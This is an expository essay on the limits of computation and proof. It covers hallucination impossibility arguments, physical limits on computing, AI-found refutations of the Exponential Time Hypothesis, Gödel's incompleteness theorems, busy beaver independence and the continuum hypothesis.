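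Mohsin and colleagues' third theorem is that any model that outputs "stops" or "never stops" for every program is factually wrong about infinitely many of them. If it were wrong about only finitely many, we could add a table of corrections and solve the halting problem, which no program can do. They point out that programmers do ask such questions, for example whether a loop will terminate. But the infinitely many errors might all involve programs far too long for anyone to write. Only finitely many programs have under a million characters, so a table of correct answers for all of them exists, though nobody knows how to fill it in.

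The third theorem also depends on forbidding the model to output "I don't know". Consider a program that runs *p* for an hour while searching for a proof that *p* never stops. If *p* stops or the search succeeds, it reports the result, and otherwise it outputs "I don't know". As long as its axioms are true, this program never gives a wrong verdict. It must output "I don't know" for infinitely many programs, since otherwise adding a finite table of the missing answers would solve the halting problem. Mohsin and colleagues accept that a model can refuse to answer, and count this as incompleteness. This incompleteness limits how much a model can answer, but doesn't force it to make anything up.

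Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes a related argument by Banerjee and colleagues, who reduce detecting a model's errors to the halting problem. At most, this rules out a detector that is right in every possible case. A detector that flagged every doubtful answer would raise some false alarms but could still be very useful.

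Answering only "I don't know" can withhold useful information. Karpowicz gives the example of a model that has information about trade negotiations between two countries but not about their outcome. "I don't know" would leave out the negotiations, while an invented 15 per cent cut in tariffs would mislead the user. The model can avoid both problems by reporting the negotiations and stating that it has no information about how they ended, though people may find this less satisfying than a confident story.

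Statistics better explains the errors people actually see. Karpowicz cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that a model with well-calibrated probabilities must hallucinate at least as often as the proportion of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. A birthday that appears in a single obituary is a typical example, because the model has no pattern to infer it from. Karpowicz also cites Suzuki and colleagues, who show that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible, even if diagonal arguments guarantee that infinitely many possible errors remain.

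## Questions that are computable but too large for any physical computer

A program that is certain to answer a question may still need more steps than any computer in our universe could carry out. This limits only the physically bounded machine, because the Turing machine, the oracle machine and the ideal reasoner can all take 10^500 steps if they need to.

### How much a kilogram can compute

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a speed limit for computers of any design. He started from Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin's theorem that a system with energy *E* needs at least *h*/(4*E*) seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where *h* is Planck's constant. Every operation changes the state of something, so a computer can do at most 4*E*/*h* operations a second. By Einstein's formula, a kilogram of matter has an energy of about 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows about 5 × 10^50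 operations a second. The fastest supercomputers of 2025 weighed hundreds of tonnes and did about 10^18 operations a second.

Nobody knows how to build Lloyd's machine, which would have to turn all its mass into energy and run at about a billion degrees. In 2002 he applied similar reasoning to the observable universe and concluded that it could have performed about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang.

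### Four hundred switches

*OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026, China Science Daily) describes a puzzle with a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Computer scientists call this puzzle 3-SAT, and they can translate many practical problems into it, including some in chip design and scheduling.

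The obvious method is *exhaustive search*, which means trying every setting. With 400 switches there are 2^400 settings, or about 2.6 × 10^120. If the whole universe had used every operation since the Big Bang to check one setting, it would have checked less than half of them. Better hardware hardly helps, because each extra switch doubles the work. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could try every setting of 193 switches in a year, and a computer as heavy as the sun could handle only about 100 more switches in the same time.

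But this calculation limits only exhaustive search, and the puzzle can be solved in other ways. If every rule involved only two switches, a laptop could finish almost at once. The rule "A on or B on" means that if A is off, B must be on, which may force C off, and so on, and the laptop can follow these chains. The puzzle has no solution exactly when, for some switch, turning it on forces it off and turning it off forces it on.

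Rules with three switches are harder, but a program can still skip many settings. Each rule excludes one of the eight settings of its three switches, so a program that sets the switches one rule at a time has at most seven possibilities to try at each stage. This reduces the total for 400 switches to about 10^113. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a better method that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985. Its running time grows like 1.618ⁿ for *n* switches, or about 10^84 steps for 400. Timon Hertli proved a rate of about 1.307ⁿ for a more recent method, which is less than 10^47 steps. These figures leave out some smaller factors, but even if each step took a thousand operations, Lloyd's kilogram would need less than a second to solve a puzzle that seemed too large for the universe.

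### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

By 1999 researchers had found a series of faster methods for 3-SAT, but all of them still took exponential time. That year Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which states that for some fixed number δ above zero, no program can solve every 3-SAT puzzle with *n* switches in fewer than 2^(δ*n*) steps. The 1985 method had an exponent of 0.69*n* and Hertli's has 0.39*n*. If the hypothesis is true, no improvement can bring the number multiplying *n* below δ. A stronger version covers puzzles whose rules name more than three switches. It states that as the rules get longer, the running time of the best possible method approaches that of exhaustive search.

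On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic published its own refutation the next day. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both proofs have versions that the proof checker Lean can verify. OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead an outside review of its proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, to help. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication.

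Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). Because √log *n* grows without limit, the exponent eventually falls below δ*n* for any δ above zero. But √log *n* grows very slowly, and if we take the formula literally, the exponent falls to a tenth of *n* only when the puzzle has about 10^43 switches.

The stronger version implies the original, so the stronger version is false too. Many other results had depended on one or the other. For example, the edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one text into the other, and the standard method for computing it takes about *n*² steps for texts of length *n*. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved in 2015 that if the stronger version is true, no method is much faster. There may still be no much faster method, but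 their theorem no longer gives us a reason to think so.

The refutation does not settle whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would prove that P equals NP. The new algorithms take less than exponential time but more than polynomial time.

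Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP. Before the refutation, Lance Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by humans or machines. A month after the refutation, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off.

### What the refutation changes

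Until October 2026, anyone who argued that even a superintelligence would need exponential time for 3-SAT was relying on a conjecture. Many supposed limits on a superintelligence also rest on conjectures. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* describes how every known approach to such problems ran into the same barrier, which led researchers to a related conjecture that no approach could get past it. The failure of known methods is decent evidence about what people will achieve soon, but much weaker evidence about what a mind that can invent new methods could achieve.

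To prove a limit, you have to rule out every program that could beat it, including those nobody has thought of. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, argue that a published proof that such puzzles need something close to exhaustive search rests on an unjustified assumption about all possible algorithms. Fortnow points out that a fast program need not follow the structure of the puzzle it solves.

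Still, the refutation does not help the physically bounded machine in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the main algorithm is exhaustive search for any puzzle with fewer than 2^(10^10) switches. A faster version in an appendix is exhaustive search for any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so the method from 1985 is better for every puzzle that could fit in our universe.

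The hypothesis could not have shown that a particular puzzle was too large for a physical machine, because it described how the work grows as puzzles get larger without limit and did not specify δ. If it had been true with δ = 0.01, its lower limit for 400 switches would have been only 2⁴, or 16, steps. Learning that the hypothesis is false does not change how hard the 400-switch puzzle is.

### Limits with proofs

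Other limits are theorems, so no cleverer method can get around them. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem* in 1965. It implies that some problems can be solved with more time but not with less, and the proof resembles Turing's. For example, a new program can take the text of any program *p*, *n* characters long, and run *p* on that text for 2ⁿ steps. If *p* has output "yes" by then, the new program outputs "no", and otherwise it outputs "yes". It always finishes, though it takes somewhat more than 2ⁿ steps. No program that always finishes within 2ⁿ steps can give all the same answers, because the new program gives a different answer when run on that program's text.

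These questions are of little interest in themselves, but the time hierarchy theorem also has consequences for more familiar ones. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on boards of any size, with more pieces on larger boards. They showed that any yes-or-no question a program can answer in exponential time can be quickly translated into a position that White can win exactly when the answer is "yes". So no program can decide in polynomial time, for every position, whether White can win. If one could, all those questions could be answered in polynomial time, which the theorem rules out.

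The result does not apply to ordinary chess, which has fewer than 10^45 legal positions. Lloyd's one-kilogram, one-litre computer could store only about 10^31 bits, too few for a table of the best move in every position. An asteroid a few kilometres wide could hold the table if it stored as many bits per kilogram.

The number of steps needed grows much faster for Presburger arithmetic, which consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication, such as "every number is either even or one more than an even number". In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger described a method that decides whether any such statement is true. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every such method needs more than 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps for some statements of length *n*, once *n* is large enough, where *c* is a fixed number above zero. If *c* were 0.1 and this bound already applied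 at 90 symbols, some statements of that length would need more than 10^150 steps, and every ten extra symbols would square the bound.

The words "once *n* is large enough" leave a gap, because a machine could have a built-in table of answers for all the shorter statements. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer closed this gap for another simple language, which describes whole numbers and finite sets of them. They proved that a circuit able to judge every statement of up to 610 symbols must have at least 10^125 gates, even if its designers build in every answer they know. That number exceeds Lloyd's limit on the operations the whole universe could have performed so far. So any machine that could exist in our universe will fail on some statement short enough to fit on half a page. Different machines may fail on different statements, and the theorem does not identify one that they all fail on.

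AI systems have started to prove limits as well. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, discusses proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November 2026 about the *permanent*, a number calculated from an *n* × *n* grid of numbers. They show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any polynomial in *n*. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, but Anthropic's proof rules out only methods that take fewer than roughly exp((log *n*)^(4/3)). For a grid of 100 rows and columns, this is about 2,000 steps, leaving out an unspecified constant, which is fewer than the 10,000 needed just to read the entries. Such a gap between the proven minimum and the best known method can close. The next day OpenAI released a proof that the work of multiplying two such grids as matrices must grow about as fast as *n*^(9/4), which matches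 the method it had published in October.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no method of predicting them takes much less work than following them step by step. His favourite examples are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule determines each new row from the one before.

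Under Rule 90, a cell is black if exactly one of its two neighbours in the previous row was black. Starting from one black cell, this produces a pattern of nested triangles. You can find the colour of any cell in the billionth row without working through the earlier rows, by comparing two binary numbers of about 30 digits each. Rule 30 is almost as simple. A cell copies its left neighbour's previous colour if the cell itself and its right neighbour were both white, and otherwise takes the opposite colour. The middle column of this pattern looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether computing the *n*th cell in this column always takes at least about *n* steps.

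There are proofs for some other systems. Matthew Cook showed that a similar system, Rule 110, can run any program, and Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later showed that it can do this without slowing the program down too much. Together with the time hierarchy theorem, these results imply that no method can jump far ahead for every starting pattern. But Wolfram's broader claim, that almost every system with complicated behaviour is irreducible, is a conjecture. Like the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it relies heavily on nobody having found shortcuts. It also concerns exact predictions, so it doesn't rule out approximate ones, such as predicting the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules.

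A faster machine can still predict an irreducible system by working through every step before the system does. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. Even if the brain is irreducible, a machine that knew its complete state and everything that would affect it could work through the same steps millions of times faster. In practice, the machine would be more likely to fail because it could not measure the brain precisely enough. Irreducibility would guarantee that no machine could predict a system only if the system already computed about as fast as physics allows.

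## Mathematical statements that the accepted axioms leave open

Presburger's method may need more time than is physically available, but it settles every statement about whole numbers that uses only addition. No program can settle every statement that uses both addition and multiplication. Some of these statements can be neither proved nor refuted from a given set of axioms, and logicians call them *independent* of the axioms.

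### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first theorem is that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic, including both addition and multiplication, leaves some statement about whole numbers neither proved nor refuted. His second theorem, which requires slightly more arithmetic, is that no such system can prove its own consistency. Neither theorem applies to some parts of mathematics. Alfred Tarski found a method that settles every question of elementary algebra about the real numbers, which is possible because the language of those questions can't define the set of whole numbers.

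The proof of the first theorem for a system F, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets out in more detail, goes roughly like this:

1. Give every statement and every proof in F a number. "Proof number *m* proves statement number *k*" is then a claim about two whole numbers. A program can check it, and F can prove or refute it for any particular pair.
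2. Construct a statement G that F proves to be equivalent to "no number is the number of a proof of G".
3. Suppose F proves G. That proof has a number, so F can also prove that G has a proof, which refutes G. F is then inconsistent.
4. Suppose F refutes G. F then proves that some number is the number of a proof of G. But if F is consistent, G has no proof, and F can show for 0, 1, 2 and every other particular number that it is not the one. So F has proved something false about whole numbers.

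Gödel had to assume that F does not make the kind of error described in step 4. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser changed G slightly so that it is enough to assume F is consistent. Step 2 avoids circularity by much the same trick as running `contrary` on its own text, since G is a statement about numbers and has a number itself.

If F is consistent, G is true, because step 3 shows that G has no proof in F. The reasoning in step 3 can also be carried out in F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G. A consistent F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem.

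### Filling one gap and opening another

Gödel's sentence G is unprovable only from the axioms of F, although people often conclude that he found a truth nobody can prove. If we add the axiom "F is consistent", which anyone who trusts F's axioms should accept, G follows in one step. The enlarged system has its own version of G, which it can't prove, and adding an axiom that the enlarged system is consistent creates a third system with the same problem.

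Gödel's G is artificial, but some more natural statements are also unprovable from the Peano axioms. One example concerns sequences like the following, which starts with 4, written as 2². Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1, or 26. Writing 26 in powers of 3, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 again gives 41. If this continues with 5, 6 and so on, the numbers grow for an extremely long time but eventually come down to 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence reaches 0 from any starting number. The Peano axioms can prove this for each particular starting number, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that the axioms can't prove it for all of them at once. Goodstein used stronger principles about infinite orderings, which most mathematicians accept.

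### Turing's and Feferman's sequences

In 1939 Turing studied what happens if we keep adding consistency statements. Stage 0 is the Peano axioms, and each stage after it adds the statement that the previous stage is consistent. Combining the axioms of all the finite stages gives stage ω. Adding the statement that stage ω is consistent gives stage ω + 1, and we can continue in the same way.

Turing showed that for every true statement of the form "no number is a counterexample", some sequence of this kind proves it by stage ω + 1. Solomon Feferman extended this in 1962 to every truth of arithmetic. He had to add a stronger assumption at each stage, that whenever the previous system proves a particular number has some property, the number has it. In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) calculate how long the sequences have to be. Their result implies that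 if there are infinitely many twin primes, some sequence of length ω + 1 proves this.

An unlimited mind could get all of arithmetic this way only if it knew which sequence to trust. A simplified version of Turing's construction shows the difficulty. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is true. We write a program that prints the Peano axioms one by one and tests another even number after each. If it ever finds a counterexample, it prints "0 = 1" as an extra axiom. Because the conjecture is true, the program prints exactly the Peano axioms. We then add the statement "the axioms this program prints are consistent". Goldbach's conjecture follows, since a counterexample would have put 0 = 1 on the list. But we have no reason to accept the consistency statement unless we already know there is no counterexample.

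Turing's sequences start from the ordinary description of the Peano axioms, so he could use this trick only at stage ω, where a program has to list infinitely many added axioms and many different programs can do this. Turing recognised the problem, and Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, quotes him as saying that his theorem is "of no value", because anyone who used it to prove Fermat's last theorem would be assuming that Fermat's theorem is true.

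Restricting ourselves to natural descriptions, which hide nothing, would require a precise definition of "natural", and Walsh points out that nobody has one. Nor is there an easier way to recognise the right sequences. Pakhomov and colleagues use a theorem by Chris Ash and Julia Knight, which implies that recognising infinite orderings of the required kind is at least as hard as answering the questions themselves. In *Axiomatization and Incompleteness in Arithmetic and Set Theory*, Wrigley (2019) argues that humans almost certainly cannot recognise such orderings, and concludes that some truths about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable, though Gödel thought none were. An ideal reasoner limited to finitely long arguments might do better, but Feferman's theorem gives no reason to think so, because it shows only that a suitable sequence exists.

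### Checking every number

A reasoner that can complete infinitely many steps, as Chalmers's can, doesn't need these sequences. Once it has proved that 0 has a property, that 1 has it, and so on for each whole number, it can use the rule that every whole number then has it. Hilbert proposed a restricted version of this rule in 1931. The Peano axioms prove each case of Goodstein's theorem, so one use of the rule proves the whole theorem.

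To find out whether there are infinitely many twin primes, the reasoner looks for a pair above 0, a pair above 1, and so on. If it finds a pair every time, the answer is yes. If the pairs run out above some number, it can confirm this by checking everything above that number, which takes infinitely many steps inside one step of the larger check. More complicated statements need more layers of checking, but every statement of arithmetic needs only finitely many, so the reasoner can settle them all. Gödel's theorems apply to formal systems, whose proofs a program can check. No program could check this reasoner's infinitely long proofs, so the theorems do not apply to it.

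### When failing to refute a statement shows that it is true

For some statements, a proof that they are independent of the Peano axioms would also show whether they are true. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, and anyone can confirm this by trying all the smaller primes. The Peano axioms are strong enough to prove the result of that calculation, so they refute the conjecture if it is false. If they can't refute it, it is therefore true.

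A logician who proved that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of the Peano axioms would therefore also have proved the conjecture. The logician's proof would have to use something beyond those axioms, so there is no contradiction. The proof would need at least the axioms' consistency, since inconsistent axioms prove every statement and leave none independent.

The same reasoning covers any statement that one number could refute by a finite calculation, such as "Antihydra never stops." *Measuring Decidability as Related to Busy Beaver Numbers* (2026) gives Turing machines for two more. One stops only if some prime larger than 65,537 is one more than a power of 2, as 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537 are. The other stops only if *n*! + 1 is a perfect square for some number *n* above 7, as it is for 4, 5 and 7 (7! + 1 = 5,041 = 71²). Hilbert's question about whether *infinitely many* primes are one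 more than a power of 2 does not have this form, and neither does the twin prime question. If there are only finitely many twin primes, no single calculation shows it, so the Peano axioms might fail to refute the false claim that there are infinitely many.

This also explains why nobody could give an example of a "no counterexample" statement and show that it is absolutely unsolvable. They would have to show that no acceptable proof could refute it, but that would show that it has no counterexample, which would settle it.

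### A busy beaver value beyond set theory

Most mathematicians accept much stronger axioms than Peano's, usually ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. Gödel's theorems apply to ZFC too, and the busy beaver numbers give a concrete example.

According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest case that anyone has found so far is BB(215). The argument runs as follows:

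1. There is a Turing machine with 215 states that goes through every proof in set theory and stops only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1.
2. If ZFC could prove the correct value of BB(215), it could also prove that this machine is still running after that many steps, because this is a finite calculation.
3. ZFC could then conclude that the machine never stops, and so that set theory is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC can't prove this unless it is inconsistent.

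*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit example, a machine with 7,910 states. It depended on a result of Harvey Friedman's that has no published proof. By August 2025 the smallest known machine had 432 states. That number fell to 215 in October 2026, when several people used ChatGPT and Claude to find smaller machines or to check them formally.

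The true limit may be far lower, but it is at least 6, because the fifth value can be proved in ZFC. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson considers conjecturing that ZFC fails to determine the values from as early as about the seventh.

BB(215) is still a definite whole number that a halting oracle or infinite checking could find, but a reasoner restricted to finite proofs would need new axioms. Adding the consistency of ZFC would settle the machine in step 1, but it might not settle other machines with 215 states. BusyBeaverWiki also lists a 493-state machine that remains independent even after we add a stronger axiom about extremely large infinite sets.

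### A decidable family with an unprovable member

*Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026) gives an example from physics in which a single program answers every question in a family correctly, but we can't prove all its answers.

A square grid holds quantum particles, each with *d* basic states. Neighbouring particles interact by one rule horizontally and another vertically. Each interaction has a lowest possible energy, but lowering the energy of one may raise that of another. The grid is *frustration-free* if some joint state of all the particles gives every interaction its lowest energy. A computer can determine whether a grid of a given size is frustration-free. The question is whether grids of every size are.

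Shiraishi proves that for each *d* there is a cutoff size. If a pair of interaction rules is frustration-free on a grid of that size, it is frustration-free on all grids. So for any fixed *d*, a program can decide every case in the family by checking one grid, even though the family contains infinitely many possible rules. The proof uses Hilbert's theorem that any infinite list of polynomial equations in a fixed number of unknowns has the same solutions as some finite part of the list. Each grid size contributes some equations, and the cutoff is the largest grid size whose equations appear in the finite part, but Hilbert's theorem does not identify that part.

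Shiraishi then constructs a pair of rules that is frustration-free if and only if ZFC is consistent. The construction converts a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC into a set of square tiles with matching rules. The tiles can cover an infinite floor exactly when the machine never stops. Each tile then becomes a state of a particle, and tiles that don't match add energy. If ZFC is consistent, the pair of rules is frustration-free on every grid, but ZFC cannot prove it.

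ZFC proves that a cutoff exists for this value of *d*, but it can't prove that any particular number is large enough. No program can compute a valid cutoff for every *d*, because the cutoffs grow at least as fast as the busy beaver numbers.

With the twin primes, "decidable" meant very little because there was only one question. Here there are infinitely many, but a program that answers them all correctly is still of limited use to someone who can't tell it from one whose cutoff is too small. A Turing machine could run the right program on these rules and output "frustration-free", but it could never justify that answer from ZFC alone.

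### The continuum hypothesis

The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. It was the first problem on Hilbert's list in 1900. In 1938 Gödel showed that ZFC can't refute it, by describing a restricted universe of sets in which the axioms and the hypothesis all hold. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC can't prove it either. He invented *forcing*, a method of extending a universe with new sets, and used it to add so many points to the line that the hypothesis failed. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent.

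The continuum hypothesis is independent in a different way from the Goldbach and busy beaver cases. No finite calculation could reveal a counterexample to it, so showing that the axioms can't refute it doesn't show that it is true. Adding consistency statements to the axioms doesn't settle it, and neither does an oracle for halting. Even a reasoner that knew every truth about whole numbers would not have the answer, because forcing can make the hypothesis true or false without changing any of those truths.

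Gödel thought the continuum hypothesis has an answer and that mathematicians need new axioms to find it. He believed they could accept an axiom because of its consequences, much as physicists accept a theory. His main candidates were *large cardinal axioms*, which state that there are infinite sets far larger than any that ZFC can prove to exist. These axioms have settled many questions that ZFC leaves open, such as whether certain complicated sets of points always have a well-defined length, but they don't settle the continuum hypothesis. *The Continuum Hypothesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes the irony that Gödel's programme fails on the very problem he chose as its test case.

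Some evidence suggests that a mind adding ever stronger axioms would not have to choose between rival answers to questions about whole numbers. Walsh describes how the systems that mathematicians have seriously proposed fall into a single order of strength, even when they contradict each other about sets. The stronger systems agree with the weaker ones about arithmetic and prove more of it. Logicians can construct artificial exceptions, and without a definition of "natural" they can't prove that natural systems will always agree. This agreement does not extend to the continuum hypothesis. Adding the hypothesis to ZFC gives a system exactly as strong, in this sense, as adding its negation, so a preference for stronger axioms favours neither.

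Hugh Woodin has made the most detailed attempts to find an axiom that decides the continuum hypothesis. He looked for axioms that would prevent forcing from changing the answers to questions about a large enough part of the universe of sets. Assuming large cardinals and a further conjecture, he proved that such axioms exist and that all of them make the hypothesis false. His favourite, (∗), implies that there is exactly one size of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the line.

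Woodin changed his mind in the 2010s. *Generalized Continuum Hypothesis*, an encyclopedia article, reports that he now believes the hypothesis is true, because of his work on "Ultimate L", a version of Gödel's slim universe with room for large cardinals. It also reports that a 2021 proof strengthened the opposite case by deriving (∗) from a variant of a separately proposed axiom. If Gödel and Woodin are right that there is an answer, an ideal reasoner would find the best-justified axiom and answer yes or no. Nobody knows which axiom that would be, and Woodin's change of mind is a good indication that the existing arguments are not decisive.

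### Many universes, or no definite question

*The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011), by Joel David Hamkins, argues that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that none of these universes is the real one. From any of them, forcing leads to a larger universe where the continuum hypothesis is true and to another where it is false, so Hamkins compares the hypothesis to a light switch. On this view the question is already settled, and the answer is the detailed knowledge set theorists have of where the hypothesis holds, where it fails and what else can be true alongside it.

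Hamkins also argues that set theorists will never settle the continuum hypothesis through the "dream solution", which is to find an obviously true principle and prove that it decides the hypothesis. They have long experience of universes where the hypothesis holds and universes where it fails. If a principle ruled out either kind, he thinks, they would doubt that it was obvious.

The philosopher Peter Koellner replies that there never was such a dream, according to *Hierarchical Multiverse of Sets* (2023). Gödel, for example, thought a new axiom need not be obvious because its consequences could justify it. People who believe in a single universe of sets can also say that forcing shows only what ZFC doesn't rule out. Similarly, physicists can describe many universes that obey Newton's laws, but that doesn't make the number of planets in ours indeterminate.

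Believers in many universes also have to decide which systems of axioms describe a legitimate universe. If every consistent system does, then some universes satisfy the Peano axioms plus the statement that those axioms are inconsistent, and the question of whether arithmetic is consistent would have no single answer either. But the argument that these universes exist relies on arithmetic being consistent. To avoid this problem, many who think that the continuum hypothesis has no answer still hold that questions about whole numbers do.

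An ideal reasoner who agreed with Hamkins would therefore refuse to answer yes or no. It would correct the assumption that there is only one universe of sets, just as we would correct Kepler's assumption that there are only six planets, and then describe what happens in each kind of universe.

Feferman, whose theorem covers all the truths of arithmetic, thought the continuum hypothesis is not a definite mathematical problem. He thought the whole numbers are clear enough that every question about them has an answer. But the hypothesis is about *all* sets of points on a line, including those that no rule describes, and he thought the idea of "all" such sets is too vague to determine whether it is true. If he was right, asking whether the hypothesis is true is more like asking how few grains make a heap than asking whether there are infinitely many twin primes.

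Feferman made this precise with a system of set theory that assumes a statement is either true or false when it concerns only the members of a given set, but not when it concerns all sets. He counted a statement as definite if the system can prove that either it or its negation is true. He conjectured that the continuum hypothesis fails this test, and Michael Rathjen proved this in 2016. The proof won't persuade people who think that "all sets of points" is already a clear idea, because the system leaves out the assumption they would use to show that the hypothesis is definite.

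On Feferman's view, an ideal reasoner would report that the hypothesis has no determinate answer and explain which idea is too vague to give it one. If "all the sets of points" picks out a definite collection, a reasoner with no limits could look through those sets and see whether any has an in-between size, at least if its infinite checks were not restricted to endless lists. Feferman and Gödel disagreed about whether the phrase does pick out a definite collection.

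## Whether Gödel's theorems separate minds from machines

Gödel believed that human reason can in principle settle every mathematical question, but he knew he had not proved it. In a 1951 lecture he defended a weaker conclusion, which philosophers call *Gödel's disjunction*. Either the human mathematical mind surpasses every machine, or there are *absolutely unsolvable problems*, meaning mathematical questions that no proof acceptable to humans could settle, from any axioms we could come to justify. If the disjunction is true, a mind that reasons in finite steps as we do can answer every question about whole numbers only if no Turing machine could match it.

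### How Gödel derived the disjunction

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) reconstructs the argument by comparing three sets of statements about whole numbers: those that are true, those that a given machine can prove, and those that an idealised human mind can prove.

1. Suppose some machine can prove exactly the statements that the idealised mind can prove.
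2. The idealised mind proves only truths, so the machine does too, and its system is consistent.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, the machine leaves some statement neither proved nor refuted.
4. The mind proves the same statements as the machine, so it can't prove or refute that statement either.
5. So if a machine matches the mind, there is an absolutely unsolvable problem.

The argument doesn't produce an example of such a problem, because finding one this way would require knowing which machine matches the mind. *On the question of absolute undecidability* (2010) notes that Gödel was quick to make a similar point about his original theorems, which give statements that one system can't settle but a stronger one can. Gödel also allowed that both halves of the disjunction might be true.

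Step 2 is false for real mathematicians, who sometimes accept faulty proofs, but Koellner's idealised mind never does. It also knows every truth of pure logic, although most of these have more symbols than the observable universe has particles, and it can prove everything that follows from what it can prove. The comparison covers only which statements the mind and the machine produce, so a machine could match the mind without thinking in the same way.

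The argument also assumes that there is a definite collection of statements this mind could prove. It is hard to be confident of this, because the collection depends on which new axioms people would accept if they had forever to think about them. A less serious worry is that some questions about whole numbers may have no determinate answer, but *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* points out that Gödel needs only one statement that is definitely true or definitely false and that the mind can't prove.

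Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions* (2020) calls this a logical mistake, because theorems of pure mathematics can't by themselves settle a question about human minds. That seems right, since mathematics establishes that the disjunction follows from the idealisations but can't establish that they describe anything.

Gödel thought both possibilities were bad for materialism. He argued that if the mind surpasses every machine, it can't be reducible to the brain, which appears to be a finite machine made of neurons. He also argued that if there are absolutely unsolvable problems, mathematics is not just our own creation, because a creator necessarily knows all the properties of what it creates. The second argument is weak, because people invented the rules of chess and nobody knows whether White can force a win.

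### Lucas's argument and the missing premise

J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem settles the matter in favour of the mind. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose somebody presents a machine and says that it can prove everything I can.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so its theorems are those of a formal system that includes arithmetic.
3. If that system is consistent, there is a Gödel sentence G that it can't prove.
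4. I can see that G is true.
5. So I can do something the machine can't, and the same goes for any other machine.

The problem is step 4, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already explained in 1960 in reply to a similar argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. I can prove only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, I have to know that the system is consistent. If the system matches my mathematical ability, this amounts to knowing that I will never contradict myself.

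Lucas replied that people are broadly consistent. They make mistakes but correct them when someone points them out, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves everything, including that 2 + 2 = 5. But people who are willing to correct their mistakes can still miss a contradiction in what they believe. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

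To show how much Lucas needs to know, Koellner adds the Riemann hypothesis to the Peano axioms as another axiom. Georg Kreisel had shown that the hypothesis can take the "no counterexample" form, so the enlarged system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote in 2018, nobody could tell whether the system was consistent, and looking at the axioms was not enough to settle it. Lucas could say that an *idealised* mind would know, for every system, whether it is consistent. But such a mind would have the power of a halting oracle, which no Turing machine has, so he would be assuming what he set out to prove.

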